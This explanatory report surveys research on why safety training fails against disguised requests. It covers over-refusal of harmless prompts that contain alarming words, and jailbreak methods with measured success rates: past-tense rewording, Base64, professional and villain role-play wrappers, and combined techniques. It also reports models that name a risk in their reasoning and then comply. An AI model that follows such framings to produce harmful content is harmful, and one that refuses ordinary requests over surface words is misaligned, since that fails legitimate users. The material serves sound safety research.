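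A reasoning model's decision to refuse or comply can still change after the prompt ends, while the model is reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS's reasoning with an analysis that presented a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases tested. An analysis arguing the opposite led it to comply with six of ten requests it would normally refuse. The samples are small and come from only one model.

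### Over-refusal and surface cues

*XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-refusal, uses the phrase "kill the lights", meaning to turn them off, to illustrate how a model can respond to the violent meaning of a word and ignore the rest of the sentence. It attributes the problem to "lexical overfitting". If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model can learn to associate the word with refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 3 refused to answer questions about how to "strangle" options (a trading strategy) and about the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

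In their measurements of Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had low harmfulness scores at the end of the request and high refusal scores afterwards. A surface cue may therefore trigger a refusal without the model representing the request as harmful. The model also sometimes answers a request even though the harmfulness score remains high, including under some jailbreaks.

Over-refusal shows that a word can affect the decision more than its meaning justifies. It does not prove that refusal is just keyword matching, since the same models answered many other XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a later benchmark, makes it possible to study this word by word, because it labels each of its 580 prompts as safe or unsafe and notes the words likely to cause a refusal. Every prompt type includes both safe and unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well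 by answering everything.

In XSTest, system messages that emphasised safety led models to refuse more unsafe prompts but also more harmless ones. Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off when they strengthened refusal directly inside the model. Both methods make models more likely to refuse without making them better at recognising harm.

### Topic, request and person

The word "harmful" can describe a topic, a request or the person making it. A question about how investigators identified the poison in a famous murder has a harmful topic, but answering it is harmless. A request for a way to poison someone without detection is itself harmful, because the answer would help someone do it. A reader can't tell from either message what kind of person wrote it, since a poisoner might start with the history question and a crime novelist might ask for the method.

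The researchers' datasets label requests rather than the people making them. A harmfulness direction computed from these datasets can at best measure how dangerous a request appears, because the model has never had information about who was really asking. In the lights example, even the topic is harmless, and only the word has a violent meaning in other contexts.

A plainly malicious request usually combines alarming words with a harmful goal, and often a stated wish to hurt someone, so a refusal gives little indication of which of these the model responded to. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by copying parts of the internal states between matched requests and measuring what changed. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, while the model's moral judgements drew on much more of its moral knowledge. In a small test with requests that were harmful in intent, OLMo-3 refused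 only about 17% of even the most severe ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten, and its refusals drew on moral content more broadly. Even open models of similar size therefore differ in how much their refusals depend on the user's apparent purpose rather than on signs of danger in the text.

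## Why does safety training fail to carry over to scenarios?

A model that refuses a plainly malicious request may answer the same request inside a story, even when the alarming words are still there. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They suggest different remedies because the first concerns what training rewards and the second concerns which examples it includes.

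### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but they do when a user gives the model a character and detailed instructions on how to play it, because a refusal would break those instructions. It would also be an odd way to continue the scene, judging by the fiction in the model's pre-training data.

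Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on. In simplified form, that training maximises

$$J = R - \beta D + \gamma T$$

Here R is the score from the model of people's preferences, D is how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and T is how well it still predicts ordinary text. β and γ are the weights the developer chooses for D and T. Refusing a harmful request can raise R, but so can following instructions, and D and T favour whatever text would normally come next. The result is a compromise even if training goes exactly as planned, and a larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict.

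### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training teaches a model to write many kinds of text, including screenplays, courtroom dialogue and simulated interviews, but safety training gives it examples of refusals in a much narrower range of settings. If a request arrives in a form those examples didn't cover, the model may be able to answer it without having learned to refuse it.

The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a way of representing data as text. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions written in Base64. GPT-4 could, but it refused harmful ones less reliably than it did in plain English, so its new skill also made it vulnerable. The argument applies less directly to stories, because fiction is common and developers can easily include it in safety data. The Tülu 3 safety data, for instance, already contains jailbreaks that people had used on real chatbots.

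*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third weakness, lack of robustness. It occurs when safety training covers a type of harmful request but includes too few examples to make refusal reliable. A disguised request could exploit any of the three.

The two original explanations lead to different predictions about scenarios. If competing objectives are responsible, a jailbreak's success should depend on how strongly the role's instructions discourage refusal, and even a familiar role could work. Under mismatched generalisation, success should depend on how much the scenario differs from the refusal examples used in training, and more varied examples should help prevent it. A demanding role in an unfamiliar story fits both explanations, so a single successful prompt rarely shows which applies.

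### What the original tests showed

Wei and colleagues built attacks from each explanation and tried them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, which is a looser standard than requiring harmful compliance.

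The best evidence for competing objectives came from controls. Two attacks contained instructions that made refusal awkward. When the researchers replaced these with instructions that didn't, one attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% and the other's from 25% to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the extra text, although the test used only 32 requests, so the drops amount to five and eight answers.

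Wei and colleagues also tested four popular persona prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks. On GPT-4, these succeeded 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the time. On Claude v1.3, three never succeeded and the fourth succeeded 9% of the time. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside these prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the framing instead of recognising the goal. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack still got Claude to answer.

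The researchers describe their confirmation as indirect, since they couldn't inspect either company's training data or the models' internal states.

### Evidence since 2023

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that rewriting harmful requests in the past tense raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with up to 20 rewrites per request. Some of that increase may come from the repeated attempts. Competing objectives can't easily explain it, because a change of tense gives the model no role to keep up and no instruction against refusing. The future tense worked less well, which suggests that the models treated questions about the past as less harmful. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the model had learned to refuse requests in one grammatical form more reliably than in another.

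But coverage doesn't fully determine which disguises work. Chang and colleagues gave their 150 small models the same safety training, measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 disguised harmful requests, and compared the results prompt by prompt. Two models built from the same pre-training run had an average correlation of 0.984, so they failed on nearly the same prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pre-trained on different data.

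Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. In a closer analysis of 12 models, those from separate runs agreed more on plain harmful requests (0.892) than on disguised ones (0.811). Safety training seems to largely determine how a model responds to plain requests, while leaving more of its response to disguised ones to chance. The effect may differ in larger models.

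### Framing as a change of weights

Farzam and colleagues describe the choice between complying and refusing as a calculation. Each goal has a list of benefits r and a list of penalties b, covering considerations such as usefulness and harm. The framing F supplies a list of weights w(F), which set how much each consideration counts. The model complies when

$$w(F)\cdot(r-b) > U$$

where U is a threshold that the model learned in training. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching net consideration and adding the results.

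Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0 and a request has a net usefulness of +3 and a net harm of −5. A framing that puts a weight of 0.3 on usefulness and 0.7 on harm gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2.6, so the model refuses. A story that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, without changing the usefulness or harm of the goal, gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = +1.4, so the model complies.

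Farzam and colleagues represent a plain request by setting every weight to 1, which in this example gives 3 − 5 = −2, again a refusal. A framing could reverse this by doubling the weight on usefulness, which gives 6 − 5 = +1, or by halving the weight on harm, which gives 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. Doubling the weight on usefulness resembles competing objectives, because the demand to be helpful is stronger. Halving the weight on harm is closer to mismatched generalisation, because the harm counts for less than it would in a familiar request. In both cases an observer sees only that the model answered, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does for role play.

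The equation describes the reversal but doesn't prove its cause. Farzam and colleagues take the weights from psychological theories of framing rather than measuring them in a model, and anyone who chooses weights after seeing the results can fit almost any pattern of refusals and answers.

The equation also rests on the assumption that framing never changes the benefits or penalties. This is plausible for a story, because usable instructions are just as usable outside it, but less so for a pretext, which can reduce the penalty if it is true.

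### The April 2026 study of combined techniques

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether a model that resists individual jailbreak techniques also resists them in combination. They argue that reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to use its existing abilities but doesn't remove them. If so, the ability to produce harmful text survives safety training, and an unfamiliar combination of techniques might bring it out. The research they cite for this is about reasoning ability, so they are applying it to safety by analogy.

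The experiment used one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. Automated and human judging together determined which answers were harmful. The jailbreak success rate was 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% for three combined.

These percentages are less precise than they look. They equal one seventh and five sevenths, matching the paper's counts of one and five successful categories out of seven, and the rates for all the other combinations are also exact sevenths. The paper defines the rate as the share of responses that were harmful, but the figures look more like the share of categories in which the attack worked. If so, they measure how many kinds of harm the attack could elicit, not how often it succeeded.

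The comparisons are also incomplete. One pair of techniques did as well as all three together. Shida and colleagues report a separate result for only one technique, so it is unclear how well the other two work alone on this model.

They propose that the jailbreak works because several demands at once overload the model's reasoning about safety. Testing this would require prompts that were equally demanding but lacked the disguise, and the study has none. They present the result as evidence of mismatched generalisation, but the tested prompts also contain pretexts, which the paper lists under competing objectives. The study shows that combining techniques made jailbreaks more effective against this model, as Wei and colleagues had found with other models in 2023, but it can't establish why.

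### Would more training examples close the gap?

Further training seems to close part of the gap. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added past-tense examples to the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model learned to refuse such requests. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, but the fix addresses one kind of rewording that the researchers already knew about.

A more general method is to teach the model that the framing shouldn't matter. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) generated several disguised versions of each harmful request, including role plays. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. Then they trained the model to respond to the disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one. This is ordinary refusal training with a different prompt,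 and it needed only 830 to 1,330 examples.

On the ClearHarm test set, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Some of the test jailbreaks resembled the training examples and others did not, so the improvement probably isn't just memorisation. However, the combined figure doesn't show how well the model handled the unfamiliar ones. The model also became substantially more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests with proper answers would fix this, but did not test it in these experiments.

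They also tried training the model's internal states, instead of its answers, to match across the two versions. Averaged over two jailbreak test sets, attacks then succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% after training on answers. But the model answered 88.3% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 75.5% after training on answers. Much of the extra safety from training on answers therefore came with more refusals of honest users.

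The variety of training examples may matter more than their number. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and then check it, and found strong robustness with as few as 500 examples. Including more types of jailbreak in the training data improved resistance to types it didn't include. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the usual methods of generating attacks for training produce examples too similar to one another to represent real jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) found a similar problem with simulated internal states. Unless the training searched for difficult cases, these states covered little of the range found in real jailbreaks, and safety improved slowly before levelling off.

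One result suggests that safety training may not need disguised examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its only harmful training examples were plain requests, and 96.58% when they also included human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests in an over-refusal test. The averages could hide weaker results on particular scenarios, but the comparison suggests that how developers train a model can matter as much as which disguises they show it.

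One reason not to rely on more examples is the number of possible scenarios. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that preference data can't feasibly cover everything in pre-training, and people can combine roles, settings and reasons in far more ways than a developer could list. The results from Chang and colleagues also suggest that examples chosen to fix one model's weaknesses may miss those of another model trained on the same data. If the competing-objectives explanation is right and the conflict between helpfulness and refusal lies in the training objective, more examples can shift the balance between the two without removing the conflict.

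There are also mathematical arguments that training can't remove every jailbreak. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Making harmful answers rare therefore doesn't rule them out. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion under its own assumptions. But neither result shows how hard such prompts are to find. Training that forced attackers to search much longer would still be useful, and the success rates above suggest that training can at least block many prompts that currently work.

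Deciding what the examples should teach is harder for dual-use requests. Consistency training assumes that the right response to the plain request is also right for every disguised version. That holds for requests that should be refused no matter who asks, but it can fail when the user has an honest reason that should change the answer, as the nurse asking about overdoses does. This is one argument for training a model to state the user's apparent intent before it decides how to respond.

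## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and comply?

Training a model to state the user's apparent intent would help most if disguises work by hiding the harm from the model. It may help little if the model sees the harm and answers anyway. Here, a model "sees" the harm if researchers can measure a difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless versions of a request, or if its written reasoning mentions the danger.

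The answer is also relevant to the two explanations from training. If the model misses the harm, that would be a form of mismatched generalisation. If it sees the harm and complies, competing objectives could be the cause, but so could mismatched generalisation, if the model has learned to refuse only in ordinary conversation. Measurements inside the model can therefore show that it recognised the harm without settling which explanation is right.

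### Role play around an unchanged request

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both standard test sets, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed requests of both kinds, word for word, inside four wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a simulated attack exercise and a historical case study. Each wrapper combines a professional persona with a demand for a written report, and none is narrative fiction.

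The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over the wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% on the plain prompts to 0–10.4% on the role-play prompts. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also included a one-line system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so both the wrapper and the system message changed. Gemma's template has no system role, so only the role-play wrapper changed, and its refusal rate also fell sharply.

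Gemma's low starting refusal rates probably come from the scoring, because this experiment used a keyword screen to label its answers. In a separate run on about half of the requests, language models judged the answers, and Gemma's refusal rate on the plain AdvBench requests was 98.8% instead of 52.7%. So the true fall was probably larger than the table suggests.

### How much of the contrast survives

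To see what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the contrast between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts by subtracting averages, the same method used to find a refusal direction. They measured it over the request tokens and again over the assistant-start tokens, for both plain and wrapped prompts.

If r is the contrast for plain prompts and δ is the contrast for wrapped ones, the projection score is

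$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the dot product, and the denominator is the squared length of r plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped prompts show the full contrast in its original direction, and 0 means they show none of it in that direction.

Suppose r is (4, 0), which has a squared length of 16. A wrapped contrast of (3, 1) gives (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, so three quarters of the original contrast remains. A wrapped contrast of (0.4, 0.5) gives 1.6 / 16 = 0.10.

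The score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it turns away from its original direction. In the second example, the wrapped contrast is only 16% as long as r and has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with it, and their product is again 0.10. In the real models, the contrast both shrank and turned. On AdvBench, it kept 88% to 99% of its length at the request, with cosines of about 0.8. At the assistant-start tokens, it kept only 17% to 29%, with cosines between 0.29 and 0.53.

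The most informative comparison uses only harmful requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly. Chowdhury and colleagues divided these by whether the model still refused them with the wrapper added. The scores below are for AdvBench, from the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Where the contrast is measured | Wrapper reversed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
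| Assistant-start tokens | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The score at the request was about equally high whether or not the model went on to refuse, but the score at the assistant start, just before the answer began, differed between the two outcomes. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where assistant-start scores were 0.17–0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35–0.40 for retained ones. The researchers call the proposed link between the harm contrast and the refusal the "safety relay", and its weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

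These ranges cover three models, because Qwen3 never refused a wrapped request and so had no second group. Some of the other models' groups were tiny. Under the academic wrapper, Llama retained four refusals on AdvBench, and Gemma and Qwen2.5 retained none. The gap persisted when the researchers excluded wrappers with fewer than 20 retained refusals and measured both groups against a common reference.

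The high score at the request is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture guarantees part of the result, because instructions placed after the request can't change the states at the request. The harmful and harmless versions also differ by the same words with and without the wrapper, so some of the surviving contrast may reflect vocabulary instead of harm. Nobody independently validated the harmless versions, and the researchers found one in AdvBench that was still harmful and another that was garbled.

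### What each part of the wrapper contributes

The researchers divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that specified the task, rules and answer format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 pairs of requests, this time using the same system-message policy for every test. The table shows the results for harmful requests, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

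| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part of the wrapper had little effect alone. If the three separate effects added up, the full wrapper would raise harmful compliance to about 36%, less than half the observed rate. Testing personas and scenarios one at a time would therefore miss most of the combined effect.

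With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. The judges marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. If every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the way that most weakened these results, the first two increases would remain, but the persona's effect could disappear.

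The table also shows why evaluations should measure more than refusals. Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined a scenario with closing instructions, but harmful compliance differed by 15 points.

The closing instructions are especially useful for deciding between the two hypotheses because they can't change the model's states at the request, yet they had the largest effect of any single part of the wrapper. So at least some of the wrapper's influence must come after the model has processed the request, although the model could still stop recognizing the harm at that later stage.

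### Can researchers restore the refusal?

A weak contrast might accompany a missing refusal without causing it, so Chowdhury and colleagues ran a repair test. They added the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, to the model's states at the assistant-start tokens of wrapped harmful requests, leaving the prompt text unchanged. In the worked example, the missing part is (4, 0) − (0.4, 0.5) = (3.6, −0.5).

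The test used requests that the models had refused in plain form but complied with once wrapped. With the best settings, Llama again refused 100% of them under every wrapper, and Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. Its refusal rate rose by 100 percentage points under the historical wrapper on AdvBench but by only 0.2 under the military one. The reverse edit, which removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

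So the states at the assistant-start tokens do affect refusal. It is less clear whether the repair restored the model's sensitivity to harm. The researchers picked the best results from many layers and strengths, testing on the same requests they had used to compute the edit. The best settings also added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding a refusal direction, so a large enough edit might produce refusals whatever the user asked. Checking this would require applying the repair to harmless role-play requests, but the published repair results cover only harmful ones.

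In a separate experiment that did include harmless requests, the researchers took prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, and shifted the states towards their average without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell in every model, but refusals of harmless requests also rose.

| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
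| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

The models with the largest reductions in harm also had the largest increases in over-refusal, as one would expect if the edit mostly made refusal more likely. The increases may overstate how much help honest users would lose, because answers to wrapped requests were often poor before the edit. Under the military wrapper, the judge marked 82% of the unedited Gemma's answers to harmless requests as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

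A narrower edit in Llama looked more selective. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of harmless requests rose by 0.4. But only 14.3% of answers to harmless requests were useful before the edit, so it had little useful behaviour to damage.

The judge also found harmful content in 31.4% of the unedited answers to harmless requests. The researchers can't tell whether the content was really harmful or the judge was wrong. If it was harmful, the wrapper itself supplied part of the harmful goal, and changing the framing without changing the goal is harder than the goal-and-framing notation implies.

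### When persuasion lowers the harm signal

Some disguises wrap the request without changing it, while others rewrite it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues examined both kinds, along with optimised suffixes, but only jailbreaks that had worked. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's message and refusal at the last assistant-start token, in each case averaging the prompt's cluster score over all layers.

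For suffixes and templates, the refusal score generally fell below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero as well, so the model's states resembled those for harmless requests. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that still scored as harmful.

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Jailbreak templates | Persuasive rewrites |
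|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Between 25% and 58% of the successful persuasive rewrites therefore scored as harmless, depending on the model. For these prompts, it is at least plausible that the model misses the harm. The same is true of nearly half the templates that worked on Qwen2, so the pattern differs between models.

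"Persuasion" also means something different here than in the Wharton experiments, which used flattery and deadlines. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the rewrite turns a request for help with a crime into a hypothetical exercise with an educational purpose, which this report calls a hypothetical with a pretext. The rewrite also softens the description of the act itself, so a lower harmfulness score could partly be a reasonable response to a milder request.

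The prompts' different endings could also account for some of the gap. In the printed examples, the template ends with the harmful request, but the persuasive rewrite ends with a reassurance. The score depends on the state at the final token alone, and Chang and colleagues found that the identity of that token dominated a similar measure in their small models.

High scores can also mislead. On a separate set of real chat messages, the Llama 2 version of the score classed about 65% of the safe ones as harmful, so its perfect result on templates may reflect a tendency to class unfamiliar text as harmful. The Llama 3 version misclassified only 16.5% of the safe messages, which makes its result on templates more convincing.

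### Models that name the risk in writing

Some models' written reasoning offers another kind of evidence. Reasoning gave Qwen3 little protection in the role-play experiments. On AdvBench, Qwen3's harmful compliance rate under the full wrappers was 97.4% with reasoning off and 91.6% with it on.

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined what such models write when they play fictional characters. They took 80 characters from an existing dataset that sorts them into four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. They matched each character with five harmful tasks from a pool of 60 and had a language model rewrite every task as a scene that suited the character. They ran the resulting 400 cases on eight models. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer complied, and its judgments matched human labels well on a sample of 200.

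The table gives attack success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Task alone | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

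All five models were safer when playing a virtuous character than when playing none. Jailbreaks succeeded much more often with egoists than with flawed but good characters. The tasks don't seem to explain the difference. When Qin and colleagues swapped the tasks between characters on Qwen3-32B, the model complied with 18% of the villains' tasks when playing paragons and 59% of the paragons' tasks when playing villains.

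The character's values may also explain why personas mattered so much more here than in the professional wrappers. Asking Qwen3-32B to play a villain raised the attack success rate by 32 points, even without a scene. Personas such as an analyst or a colonel, whose jobs imply no particular wish to cause harm, raised harmful compliance by only about 4 points on their own.

Four of the models exposed their reasoning. For the villain scenes, the judge recorded whether the reasoning identified the request as harmful and whether it included an argument that the model had to comply to stay true to the character.

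| Model | Complied | Named the risk | Argued for staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% |

Qin and colleagues state that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identifies the harm and then justifies complying. The figures don't support so high a number, because the three models that usually complied named the risk in only 54% to 66% of all cases. Their average rate for the staying-in-character argument is 92%, but that includes cases in which the model never named the risk.

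The table still puts limits on how often a model both named the risk and complied. Qwen3-32B complied in 86% of cases and named the risk in 66%, so it did both in at least 52% of cases, or about 60% of the successful jailbreaks. The highest possible share is 77%. The same calculation gives 57% to 76% for DeepSeek and 38% to 74% for Qwen3-8B. These models therefore often name the risk and comply anyway, but in roughly a quarter or more of the successful jailbreaks, their reasoning never mentioned the risk.

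GPT-OSS named the risk most often and complied least. With only four models, this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to conclude that recognising harm makes no difference.

### Is it moral disengagement?

Qin and colleagues explain the pattern with psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. It describes how people act against their own standards without condemning themselves, for example by using euphemisms, shifting responsibility or claiming that the harm serves a higher purpose. They adapted eight of these mechanisms as labels for what models write, but don't claim that the models have the corresponding psychological states.

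The most common label by far was "moral justification". Bandura used this term for presenting harm as serving a moral purpose. The adapted definition requires only an argument that complying is necessary to stay faithful to the character. That argument need not include a moral claim, since the user had told the model to play the character. "Competing objectives" describes the same reasoning without relying on a theory of human self-respect.

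The justification also doesn't reliably lead to compliance. Qwen3-8B gave it in 93.9% of cases but complied in 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of cases it gave the justification without complying. The failure doesn't require a written justification either. Llama 3.1 70B answered without written reasoning, and its success rate still rose from 35% with the flawed but good characters to 76% with the egoists.

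A separate question is whether the written reasons drive the decision. Qin and colleagues hid the final answers and asked a judge to predict from the reasoning alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the reasoning isn't just an excuse written after the decision. But if the reasoning ends with a decision to comply, the judge could predict the answer equally well even if the reasons before it had no effect.

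They also trained Qwen3-8B on 180 examples in which the character considers and rejects the argument for staying in character. The attack success rate on new cases fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, as their account predicts. However, RealSafe-R1, which was trained on general safety reasoning, had a rate of 5.0% on the same cases. Training against this justification can evidently help, but the comparison is not evidence that the justification is the main reason the attacks work.

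### Which explanation fits which disguise

The answer seems to depend on whether the disguise surrounds the request or rewrites it. When a professional persona or scenario surrounds an unchanged request, the evidence better fits the explanation that the model recognizes the harm and complies anyway. The harm contrast at the request stays strong, and instructions placed after the request greatly increase compliance even though they can't change that contrast. Most of the templates Zhao and colleagues tested on the two Llama models also support this explanation, though the results for Qwen2 are split.

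The evidence is more mixed for pretexts and hypotheticals that reword the request. The model's failure to notice the harm could explain a substantial minority of the successful persuasive rewrites on Llama 3 and Qwen2, and a majority on Llama 2. The scenes in *Knowing-but-Doing* fall in between, as one might expect, since they combine a character with a reworded, persuasive request. The models often named the risk in those scenes, but far from always.

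The evidence on fiction is thinner. If models complied because they thought nothing in a story could do harm, that excuse should appear often in their reasoning. The judge found it in only 3% to 8% of the villain cases from the three models that usually complied, which counts against this explanation for compliance, at least when models play villains. Researchers haven't yet separated a change of product from the other closing instructions. The Wharton experiments on social pressure did not examine internal states, but the more natural guess there is that models see the harm and comply, since pressure doesn't disguise the answer.

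Having the model state the user's intent before it answers should therefore help more when a disguise has reworded the goal. When the request is still stated openly, the model more likely needs training to act on its existing internal representation of the harm.

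## How often do disguised requests succeed, and how much does it matter?

Published success rates for disguised requests range from almost zero to nearly 100%, partly because researchers define success differently. For instance, Wei and colleagues used a looser standard than Chowdhury and colleagues, who measured harmful compliance.

### Three success rates from one test

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 disguised harmful requests. The model refuses 40 of them and answers the other 60. Of those answers, 35 contain the harmful content, while 25 are too vague to use or tell the story but leave out the instructions. A specialist then checks the 35 and finds that 20 are accurate.

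| What the researcher counts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are not refusals | 60 | 60% |
| Answers with the harmful content | 35 | 35% |
| Answers whose harmful content is accurate | 20 | 20% |

The disguise prevented a refusal in 60% of cases, and the rate of harmful compliance was 35%. The 20% figure is closest to what an attacker gains, but it is the hardest to measure because someone with the right expertise has to check each answer. The 15 inaccurate answers could still do harm, since faulty instructions for handling explosives can hurt people and an attacker with some knowledge might correct the mistake.

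The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For the same model, a study that allows one attempt could therefore report 5%, and a study that allows ten could report 40%.

### Errors by automated judges

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use software to identify successful jailbreaks. The simplest method, searching for refusal phrases, can be badly inaccurate, as it was for Gemma in the role-play experiments. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, instead uses a panel of language models and a separate list of scoring criteria for each request.

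FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, also uses a language model as a judge. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies, how closely it addresses the attacker's goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contains (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on content.

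To check the judge, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't real successes and missed 23.6% of those that were. If p is the true success rate, f the rate of false alarms and m the rate of misses, the judge will on average report

$$\hat{p} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

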